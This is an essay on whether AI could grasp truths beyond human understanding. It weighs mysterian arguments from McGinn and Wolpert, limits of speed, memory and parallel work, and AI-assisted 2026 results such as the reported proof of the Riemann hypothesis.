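Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn overlooks the last of these. In quantum mechanics, each way that something can happen has a number called an amplitude, and physicists add the amplitudes, then square the total to get a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits. With only one slit open, the amplitude is 0.1, so the probability is 0.1², or 1 per cent. With both open, the amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the difference between the two routes. At some spots the probability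 is (0.1 + 0.1)², or 4 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent we would intuitively expect. At others it is (0.1 − 0.1)², or zero, so opening the second slit stops particles from arriving there at all.

Anyone can do this arithmetic, and experiments confirm such predictions very accurately. Yet hardly anyone finds it natural that giving a particle a second route to a place can stop it from getting there. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the theory's main developers, said that nobody understands it. If a true theory of consciousness were like this, people could discover and use it but still find it baffling.

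The feeling may also fade. It once seemed absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physicists who work with quantum mechanics for years often sense that an answer is wrong before they do the calculation.

This is a good reply to the argument from bewilderment, but McGinn has another argument, about where people get their concepts, that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Vlerick and Boudry answer that science proceeds by trying out hypotheses and improving them, which McGinn ignores. They grant in a note that they have not shown that human minds can grasp everything.

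They also say that a lack of intuitive grasp does not meaningfully affect the prospects of science, which seems too strong. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) write in *The end of science?* that physicists need trained intuitions to explore cases beyond solvable textbook examples. If nobody could develop an intuition for a theory, it might be usable once somebody had written it down but very hard to find. An AI with the right intuitions would then have a large advantage, but not a difference in kind as long as people could eventually find the theory by trial and error.

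### Brains with paper, telescopes and colleagues

McGinn compares philosophy to flying. Human bodies are good at walking, fairly good at swimming and hopeless at flying, and he thinks it would be wishful to blame our failure to fly on the way we flap our arms. Vlerick replies that people do fly in aeroplanes.

Boudry and colleagues develop this into a general objection. McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor describe the limits of a single brain without equipment, but science has never depended on a single brain working that way. Instruments turn X-rays and gravitational waves into something people can see or hear. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, and computer models simulate the climate, which is too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Thousands of people helped find the particle called the Higgs boson, and although probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery,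 together they do.

In The Conversation, Boudry imagines alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and find small bands of hunter-gatherers, whose brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at ordinary speeds. The aliens report that these creatures will never understand curved space-time. They turn out to be wrong, though human brains have hardly changed since. The story is a good reason to be cautious about predicting what humans will never know, but it doesn't show that every such prediction would fail, since the aliens could have said the same about chimpanzees and so far been right.

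Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to human knowledge to be more like a swamp than a wall. Each step would take more effort than the last, but none would be impossible. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. The 100th then takes about 12,500 years and the 200th about 173 million years. Humans would never make the 200th discovery in practice, though they could in principle. So if Boudry and colleagues are right, a smarter AI could still get much further than humans without differing from them in kind.

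They also put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a problem will always defeat humans. That person should show that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, will bring humans any closer to solving it. Nobody could show this by checking each combination, because even twenty aids can be combined in more than a million ways.

But a single argument can sometimes rule out endless combinations. Turing's proof about stopping programs, for example, applies to every program. To argue this way, a defender of McGinn would need to find a feature that every human method shares and that the true theory of consciousness lacks. The CALM conjecture is an attempt at this, but it is far too vague to support a proof.

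The demand is also stronger than a comparison of humans with AI requires, because a fair comparison already excludes aids that find their own methods. But many other aids remain, and McGinn has not ruled them out.

### Wolpert's case from evolution

David Wolpert, the physicist who proposed the hyper-computer, thinks that human limits are severe even with all these aids. Wolpert (2022) points out in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* that the brain uses more energy per gram than almost any other organ. Eyes and immune systems are also very complicated, yet they are common among animals, while a high level of abstract intelligence is extremely rare. Wolpert infers that such intelligence usually doesn't benefit an animal enough to justify the energy it uses. Evolution should therefore have given humans little more than they needed to live as hunter-gatherers in Africa.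 If a complete account of reality requires an ability that didn't help them survive, and that wasn't a side effect of one that did, humans don't have it.

This argument is weakest on side effects, since the abilities behind quantum physics must have come as by-products too, and we can't tell how far those by-products extend. Wolpert recognizes this difficulty and suggests that tools and culture enlarged each other in a feedback loop, which strengthened the abilities people started with but may never have added a wholly new kind. On his view, the distance between hunting and modern physics may seem vast to us and yet be only a "small divot" compared with what remains.

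He adds two arguments from statistics. One is that life on Earth has kept acquiring new kinds of mental ability, so future organisms will probably have some that no living species has. That is likely, but a new ability doesn't always make new problems solvable. Bats could find their way by echoes long before people could, but people later built sonar to do the same thing.

The other uses Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones. Suppose that a fraction p of all species can grasp the whole of reality, and that we begin by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. We then look at n species, and all of them fail. The probability that the next one succeeds is

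∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Wolpert says that billions of other species have existed and that every one of them fails, because human science already contains things that none of its members could understand. With n at one billion, the chance that humans succeed is about one in a billion.

Wolpert calls this argument crude, and it has serious problems. Laplace's rule assumes that nothing we know distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones. But we already know that humans are unusual in the ways that matter here. A billion other species have also failed to build a rocket, so before the first launch the rule would have given humans a one in a billion chance of ever building one.

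Species are not independent trials, because they inherit their brains from common ancestors. If a thousand kinds of beetle fail the test, that should count as closer to one failure than to a thousand. The test also favours humans, since other species fail it by not understanding what humans have found out. Finally, the result depends heavily on which species we count.

| Species counted | Failures (n) | Chance that humans can grasp everything |
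|---|---|---|
| All other species that have ever lived, taken as one billion | 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in a billion |
| The other living great apes | 7 | 1 in 9 |
| Other species with written mathematics | 0 | 1 in 2 |

The last figure is the assumption we started with, because no other species has written mathematics. Humans may well have the limits Wolpert describes, but counting species is very little evidence of whether they do.

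### Mathematics in strings of symbols

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five), and a proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert doubts that this is a coincidence. People developed language to talk to one another round the campfire, and he sees no reason why all of reality should fit into it. An ant that expressed its whole theory of the world in scent trails might think itself lucky to have just the right tool. Similarly, Wolpert argues, mathematics may seem to describe nature remarkably well only because it describes the small part of nature that people can conceive of.

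He may be right, but an AI would have the same limit. Its program and everything it has learned form a finite string of 0s and 1s. A truth that no finite string can express would therefore be beyond any AI that runs on an ordinary computer, however intelligent. So this argument gives no reason to expect a difference in kind between AI and humans.

The same applies to Wolpert's series of ever stronger systems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the stronger system then has another unproved truth, and so on without end. Wolpert imagines aliens who are further up the series than we are. An AI that reasoned from a fixed set of axioms would also have stronger systems above it, and people can add axioms just as it can.

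Wolpert himself sets these results aside because people can describe them. He is more interested in ideas that humans could not conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that steers by the chemicals around it, has no notion of a question, let alone answers to questions about physics. A full understanding of reality may likewise require some equally basic idea that no human brain can form.

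### What could an AI tell us?

Wolpert hopes that our descendants will be able to say whether such truths exist. He expects minds far more advanced than ours within 50 to 100 years, in the form of engineered organisms, AIs or a mixture of the two. He thinks this will come from networks of AIs rather than a single powerful system. The AIs would deal with one another through "smart contracts", which are agreements written as programs that run automatically. Since these contracts can contain any program, no general method can predict what such a network will do, and Wolpert concludes that its behavior will be beyond human mathematics even in theory. But this is Turing's result about programs again. It limits AIs as much as people, and it doesn't prevent either from predicting many particular cases.

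He assumes humans will go extinct soon after their successors arrive. Before that happens, he says, we can "simply ask our question of them". If the answer depended on an idea that people cannot form, it might mean as little to them as a lecture on primes would to a dog. They might still learn that the idea existed. Suppose a woman blind from birth holds two balls that feel exactly alike, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She can put them behind her back, swap them or not, and ask him whether she did. If he were only guessing, the chance of his being right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. If he does get ten in a row right, she has good evidence of a real difference between the balls, although she has no idea what red looks like.

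People could test an AI in the same way, by checking whether it reliably told apart things that seemed identical to humans. With its help, they could even use the difference. Vlerick mentions a colour-blind man who can pick out red objects because his wife tells him which ones are red. But he depends on her for every new object, so she is the one who solves the problem.

### Naming a problem beyond us

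DragonGod replies that people should at least be able to describe a problem that they can't solve. But if the missing problems are of Wolpert's kind, which nobody can frame, DragonGod's list would be empty whether or not they existed. Boudry thinks that since nobody can say anything about such questions, it is arrogant to assume that some of them will stay unknown forever.

The search does provide some evidence about useful problems, because people can often describe what they want without knowing how to get it. A chimpanzee cannot conceive of a refrigerator, but it would presumably like its fruit to last longer. Similarly, people can ask for a cure for ageing or a journey to another galaxy, even if the method would be beyond them. So DragonGod's list should include anything that would satisfy a wish people already have. It would leave out whatever only a smarter mind would think of wanting,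 as a chimpanzee's list would leave out a proof that there are infinitely many primes. People also cannot tell from the description of a wish alone whether they will ever fulfil it.

McGinn's problems are different, because people have been describing them for centuries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw this as a flaw in the comparison with animals. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime, but it can't understand the question either. Humans do understand the question of how brains produce experiences, which suggests that they are not in the dog's position. Uriah Kriegel went further and argued that it makes no sense to say that people understand a problem but could not, even in principle, understand what would count as a solution. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against Kriegel's argument.

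McGinn's example of beings who cannot think of gaps inside objects seems to answer both objections. These beings understand that a sponge gets smaller when they squeeze it and want to know why, but lack only the concept needed to explain it.

However, the story is less convincing if the beings have paper and plenty of time. They could measure how much different materials shrink and look for a formula. They might find one that gave the right results by subtracting a quantity from an object's volume. They would then have a theory that worked, even though they did not think of the quantity as empty space. In the same way, people searching through all possible texts would come across any theory of consciousness that can be written down. Such a theory would be out of reach in principle only if they could not recognise it as true.

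Most scientific theories would not qualify, because people can test their predictions, and in mathematics computers can already check a proof line by line. Consciousness is a better candidate than most. A theory might say that a bat feels something when it hears an echo and that a thermostat never feels anything. People could read both statements, but they know of no observation that would show whether either is true. McGinn would say that a mind with the right concepts could see why both have to be true, just as people who know that water expands when it freezes can see why ice has to float.

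## When does being faster or having more memory become a difference in kind?

At a million times human speed, a machine would get through ten thousand years of human thought in 3.65 days. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom takes such speeds seriously for physical reasons: he estimates that electronic components run ten million times as fast as neurons, and that signals travel between them about two million times as fast as between neurons.

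How much the machine gains depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Solving n equations in n unknowns by the usual school method takes roughly n³ steps, so twice as many equations take eight times as long. Finding the best selection from n items by trying every possible selection takes 2ⁿ steps, because each extra item adds a yes-or-no choice and doubles the number of selections. Suppose a person can manage at most n = 30 in each case.

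| Task | Steps | Person | Machine, in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading n books | n | 30 | 30 million |
| Solving n equations | n³ | 30 | 3,000 |
| Trying every selection from n items | 2ⁿ | 30 | 50 |

A machine that is a million times faster can solve a system with 100 times as many equations in the same time, because the work grows with the cube of the number of equations and 100³ is a million. But it can add only about 20 items to the selection problem, because each extra item doubles the work and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

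For tasks like the last one, a better method helps far more than speed. Trying every divisor takes ten times as long for each extra digit in the smaller prime, so a millionfold speed-up allows six more digits in that prime and twelve more in the product. That would take someone from factoring 40-digit numbers to factoring 52-digit ones. With methods devised since about 1980, an ordinary laptop factors an 80-digit number in minutes.

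Speed alone cannot make a difference in kind, but it can put a problem out of reach in practice, depending on how long humanity lasts. If a machine thinks about a million times faster than a person and human civilisation has ten thousand years left, people working in succession could not finish a chain of thought that takes the machine more than four days. With five billion years left, they could finish any chain that takes the machine less than five thousand years.

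### Many people or one fast thinker

There are eight billion people, so they might hope to match the machine by dividing up the work. That works only for steps that they can do at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the limit. If workers can share a fraction p of a task, and the rest has to be done in order, then s workers finish it

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster than one. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, give two examples. When people can share 95 per cent of the work, no number of workers can make it go more than 20 times faster, and when they can share only half, the limit is 2.

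Consider a project that would take one person a hundred years.

| Share of the work that people can divide | A million people | One person, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 years | 53 minutes |
| 95% | 5 years | 53 minutes |
| 99.9% | 37 days | 53 minutes |

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of up to five AI agents, giving each team twenty small programming jobs. When most of the jobs depended on earlier ones, extra agents hardly helped. When nearly all were independent, the theoretical maximum for five agents was about 3.6 times the speed of one, but two of the three models tested fell well short of the law's limits.

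Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to work together, includes a simple model of how much time it takes. Suppose keeping in touch with one colleague takes 1 per cent of a person's time, and everyone keeps in touch with everyone else. A group of 50 then does the work of about 25 people, and a group of 101 has no time left for work. If people report only to a manager, they lose less than 2 per cent of their time on average, however large the group. But then two people in different departments never speak directly, which is a serious drawback if the solution depends on combining what they know.

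Extra workers are more useful for doing more things at once than for finishing one thing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this point to the computer scientist John Gustafson. A million researchers can work on a million diseases at once, even if they can't cure any one of them a million times faster. Groups also bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, although *Superintelligence 5* points out that a single fast system could try different approaches one after another.

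### What people lose by talking

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three limits. People live for less than a million hours, each has one brain of fixed power, and nobody can copy what is in one brain into another. Language and teaching partly make up for the inability to copy. Machines can avoid that limit entirely, because what one system has learned can be copied directly into another as a file.

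Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expert typist types ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the estimate contested and puts speech at about 39 bits per second, which is still low. Someone who learned 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Passing it all on in speech would take about 25 years of talking, while a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer it in about five minutes.

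This comparison exaggerates the loss, because a listener who already knows the subject can work out a great deal from a few words. But some knowledge is very hard to put into words. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells the story of a fire officer who ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed. He could give the order but couldn't explain the judgement behind it, which he at first put down to extrasensory perception. In a later interview, he worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire; the real fire was in the basement.

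Today's AI agents often lose information in the same way because they coordinate in ordinary language. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that this makes teams of agents less efficient than ordinary parallel computers, whose messages have exact meanings.

### Ideas too large to hold in mind

People also have very little working memory. The familiar figure of seven items goes back to the psychologist George Miller in 1956. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* gives a later figure of roughly four, and describes a dispute over whether working memory has a fixed number of slots or a limited resource that people spread more thinly as they add items. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recalled about three items when experimenters stopped them from silently repeating what they had heard.

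These limits are less severe than they seem, because an item can be a "chunk" made up of smaller ones. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, which has eleven letters but is only three chunks to someone who knows the abbreviations AWOL, NASA and MIA. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) describes how strokes form letters, letters form words, words form phrases and phrases form paragraphs. If every chunk held four smaller ones, ten levels would cover about a million basic items, and a person would never have to think of more than four at once.

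This only works if the idea divides neatly into parts. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each. They made more mistakes on longer lists, mostly by answering with another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which went where. Oberauer concludes that working memory limits the number of temporary links people can maintain. A list on paper preserves the items, but a problem may be hard because of how all the items affect one another.

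DragonGod thinks that pen and paper, or a computer, can make up for any shortage of working memory. We can test this with a puzzle that seems to need a large memory. A hundred switches flip at random, and a lamp is lit whenever an odd number of ten particular switches are on. People have to find out which ten by watching. Even someone who watched nine of the ten together would see no connection with the lamp, so nobody can work out the group a few switches at a time. There are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, and trying them at a minute each would take one person 33 million years.

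Yet someone who knows algebra can solve the puzzle with a pencil in a few weeks. They write down a little over a hundred settings of the switches, treat each as an equation about even and odd numbers, and solve the equations by the usual method. No step involves more than a few symbols. This supports DragonGod's view, because a person with a tiny working memory can still find an answer that depends on ten things at once. But someone had to think of the algebra first, and a person who can consider only a few things at a time may be much less likely to think of the method that a harder problem needs.

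Working from paper notes is also slow. Looking through a million notes at one per second takes about twelve days, so a line of thought that required a thousand passes would take more than thirty years. A machine that held all the notes in memory might finish in minutes. Extra memory therefore acts partly as extra speed, with the same limits.

More speed or memory can also change what kind of answer a mind looks for. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that they have to come from an enormous table. The fastest people use around 50 moves, following methods that fit into a short booklet and are far easier to learn. People could make the table by hand in principle, but nobody would want to solve a cube that way.

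### How far could AI exceed human experts?

Sotala asks how far AI could exceed human experts, and begins with what makes an expert good. Experts learn to recognise patterns, and in unfamiliar situations they imagine what would happen next. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, these mental simulations usually contain no more than about three causes and six steps. Klein describes a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a free market, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less able experts named two of these factors but did not produce a simulation.

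Computer models already handle tens of thousands of variables. Sotala suggests that an AI with a larger working memory could build much bigger simulations than people can, and could follow many lines of enquiry at once while a main process kept track of them all. People are not good at following several lines at once. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

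Sotala also draws on a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. This shows that prediction can improve substantially within the human range. The tournament is weaker evidence about memory because, as Sotala acknowledges, the best forecasters probably didn't consider many more factors than the rest. They may simply have chosen better ones.

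There is also little sign that extra ability stops being useful at the top of the human range. In a long study of talented American children, 3.8 per cent of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1 per cent by ability later earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of those in the highest quarter and 19 per cent of a group selected as the top one in 10,000. Schooling and choice of career may explain some of this. Still, Sotala sees no reason why the benefits of intelligence should end at the human limit, which depends on such things as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses. He concludes that AI could substantially exceed human experts. His evidence concerns how accurately and quickly minds learn, so it doesn't suggest that an AI could learn something that people never could.

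### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that American inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade and their average team size by about 17 per cent per decade, and that they were becoming less likely to switch fields. In related work, he estimated that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors typically began active research at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000.

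Progress also takes more people than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

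A physicist in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion described how experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, became harder. The first experiment, which won a Nobel prize, was fairly simple once someone had thought of it. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two perfect sheets with an insulating layer between them, attaching wires in exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath, without leaving a wrinkle.

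If productivity falls because the easier discoveries are gone, progress with a fixed number of researchers would slow without stopping, much like the swamp that Boudry and colleagues describe. But the rising age at which people become ready for research could be a bigger obstacle. If it kept rising by eight years per century, by about 2500 nobody would start before the age of 70. That is only an extrapolation, and good teaching counteracts the rise. Schoolchildren now learn in a few months some mathematics that took the best minds of the seventeenth century decades to work out.

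Specialisation is the usual solution, and it works when each part of a problem fits into a lifetime and the parts need to exchange only simple results. The people who design an airliner's engines, for example, don't need to know how the cabin lights work. Specialisation works less well when a discovery depends on noticing something that five fields have in common, and each field takes fifteen years to learn. One person would need 75 years of study before starting. Five specialists could start much sooner, but they would have to find the connection by talking to each other. An AI could learn all five fields and then make any number of copies of itself.

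If some insight required two hundred years of thought in a single mind, and notes couldn't replace that mind's grasp of the subject, even a civilisation with unlimited time would never reach it, because none of its members would live long enough. By a strict reading of the definition, the insight would be out of reach in principle. But people who lived for a thousand years could reach it by using the same kind of mind for longer, so this still seems to be a shortage of time. Nobody has identified a problem like this, and any answer that people can check step by step is not one, since successive generations could continue the search.

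### Limits on the machine

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking, an instance of Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster still needs two years, about a fifth of the original time. Some critics, such as Bill Hibbard, expect AI to learn slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world. Sotala replies that much of the feedback already exists in records. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published games than playing opponents, and an AI could study vast numbers of papers and conversations in the same way. Sotala is probably right that an AI could learn a great deal before running its own experiments, but old records may not show whether a new drug causes harm after ten years.

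More precise measurement doesn't always help much either. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only about 40 days, because a million is about twenty doublings.

Physics also limits how large a fast mind can be. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A single mind that fast would have to fit into a small space or work with long delays between its parts. Some experiments may also be impossible for anyone. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter would not catch one graviton, the supposed particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. But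 she adds that such arguments are only as good as the theories behind them, and physicists have since proposed other ways of testing quantum gravity.

DragonGod doubted superintelligence because he expected many useful tasks to need exponential time, like trying every selection from n items, so that even a vast increase in computing power would achieve little. That now looks too pessimistic for some of these tasks. Computer scientists had widely assumed that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time, until AI refuted this in October 2026. If a task needs 2 to the power of √n steps, which is less than exponential, a millionfold speed-up would raise the largest size someone can solve from 30 to about 650. If it needs 2 to the power of n steps, the same speed-up would raise it only from 30 to 50.

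Other tasks are known to need exponential time, including perfect play in chess as the board grows, if games can be any length. Nobody yet knows whether problems like 3-SAT have methods as quick as the one for equations. But even before the refutation, DragonGod's argument was weaker than it looked, because these results concern exact answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, and simple methods usually find one that is nearly as short.

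### Is a large enough lead all that matters?

Several of DragonGod's readers replied that it hardly matters whether an AI differs from people in kind or only in degree, because resources are finite and whoever solves a problem first can take the patent, win the market or win the war. Hossenfelder makes the related point that people may have to solve some problems to survive and continue solving others, so a problem that takes too long may become one they can never solve. For example, if an asteroid is going to hit the Earth in ten years, a method of deflecting it that takes eleven years to find is useless.

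Accuracy is another example. If someone has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a plan with 14 steps will fail more often than it succeeds. One reader imagined reducing that chance to 0.000001 per cent. A plan could then have 69 million steps before failure became more likely than success. People can also reduce their errors by checking. If three people do each step independently and accept the majority's answer, the chance of a mistake falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. But this takes three times as much labour, and a rival may act before they finish.

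This reply is convincing about most races and conflicts. An AI could outcompete people using only thoughts that people could also have, if it did the equivalent of a century of thinking in about an hour. But a lead in speed and scale can't decide every contest. A careful child can draw with any machine at noughts and crosses, and in a race to finish a two-year experiment, the faster thinker may gain only a few weeks.

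The reply also leaves DragonGod's question open, and the answer has some practical importance. Suppose people refuse to act on an AI's plans until they have worked through them. They will eventually understand the plans if the AI is ahead only in speed and memory, though it may take centuries, but they never will if it differs from them in kind.

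## Has AI solved any problem that people would not have solved?

By December 2026, AI had solved several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades. Nobody can test whether people would eventually have solved them without AI. The results also cannot show a difference in kind between AI and human ability, because people could in principle find any proof that they can check step by step. At most, the results could show that some solutions were beyond people in practice.

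To judge whether people would have solved a problem without AI, we can ask how long they had tried, how close they had come, whether the method was new to them, and how soon they could rework it. None of these is decisive. People took 358 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and an observer at almost any time before then might have concluded that they never would. Being able to rework a solution quickly doesn't show that people would have found it, either. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned to use the vending box by watching a trained chimpanzee, though they might never have worked it out alone.

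### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any given limit. Up to a million, the formula predicts 78,628 primes and there are 78,498, so the error is 130. Up to a trillion, the error is 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is a thousand for a million and a million for a trillion. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis was true.

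Riemann's hypothesis is about the zeta function. The inputs that make this function zero, called its zeros, determine the error, and he guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on one straight line. People could measure progress by the share of these zeros they had proved to be on the line. They passed one-third in 1974, two-fifths in 1989 and five-twelfths, or about 42 per cent, in 2020. A few months before the full proof, a research version of Anthropic's AI model Claude raised the share to more than 67.25 per cent, according to the announcement of a lecture by the mathematician Youness Lamzouri. At people's pace since 1974, that increase would have taken about 140 years.

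This shows how much faster AI was progressing, but not how far people were from a full proof. Even a result that covered 100 per cent of the zeros in this sense would allow rare exceptions, and one exception would make the hypothesis false.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that several proof-checking programs had verified it by the next day. Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler, related hypothesis.

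*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a map of the code that readers drew up within days, describes one hard step and two that experts understand well. If a zero lay to the right of the line, the count of primes would keep rising too far above its expected value. The hard step shows that this doesn't happen in certain long stretches of numbers, each running from a number Y to Y to the power of 3/2 (from a million to a billion, for instance). There are such stretches beyond any given number, and each is long enough to reveal the effect of a zero to the right of the line. So there are no zeros there, and because zeros come in mirror-image pairs, there are none to the left either.

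The hard step relies on theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Mathematicians have used them for decades, but Claude suggested chaining about √x of them together to handle primes up to x, or about a thousand lifts when x is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish his colleagues.

The proof appears to rely on theory that people developed. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. After a first look at the proof, he wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it appeared to use the full power of two modern bodies of theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

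In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador likewise reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. He sorted the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the three human proofs he examined, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. Zador is not a mathematician, and he relied on an automatic analysis of file names, so the figures are rough, but they fit the idea that Claude's advantage was breadth. Specialists in a dozen fields might have found the same connections, but only by talking to one another.

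Zador compares the proof to the victory of the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched further than any person could. Yates instead compares it to "move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. If Yates's comparison is right, people were unlikely to find the proof but could have found it.

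Experts have been less able to recognise Alpöge's own outline of the argument. One said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". The method may be strange, or the outline may just be bad. Alpöge wrote it before he had mastered all the mathematics, and he expects others to find much shorter arguments. By early December mathematicians were still working through the code. On 1 December hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

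It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to AI. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), calls Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge chose the approach, so part of the method came from a person, although Claude got ahead of him near the end.

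Few people expected the proof so soon. Tao had guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected it in 2035. These dates allow for help from AI, so they are weak evidence of how long people would have needed alone.

The closest thing to a control experiment is Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than 900 pages long. He wrote it without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has many problems. If Masullo can repair it without borrowing from the AI proof, people would have solved the problem anyway, and not much later. We would learn very little from a failure,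 because many earlier attempts have failed too.

### Fluids, points and needles

In several other results, AI extended work that people had already started. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's models proved in September that it can if an outside force pushes the fluid. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that it can without an outside force.

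Their programme began with Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier work Tao (2026) credits in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. Tao also says the November proof followed one of the expected routes. On this route, a computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

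In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points on a plane. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points grows only slightly faster than n. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the conjecture had been open for 80 years. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, said the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he would not credit the solution itself to any human.

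A wave can build to a high, narrow peak at one moment, but it cannot stay that sharp. The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, specifies how much gentler the wave must be on average over a stretch of time. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

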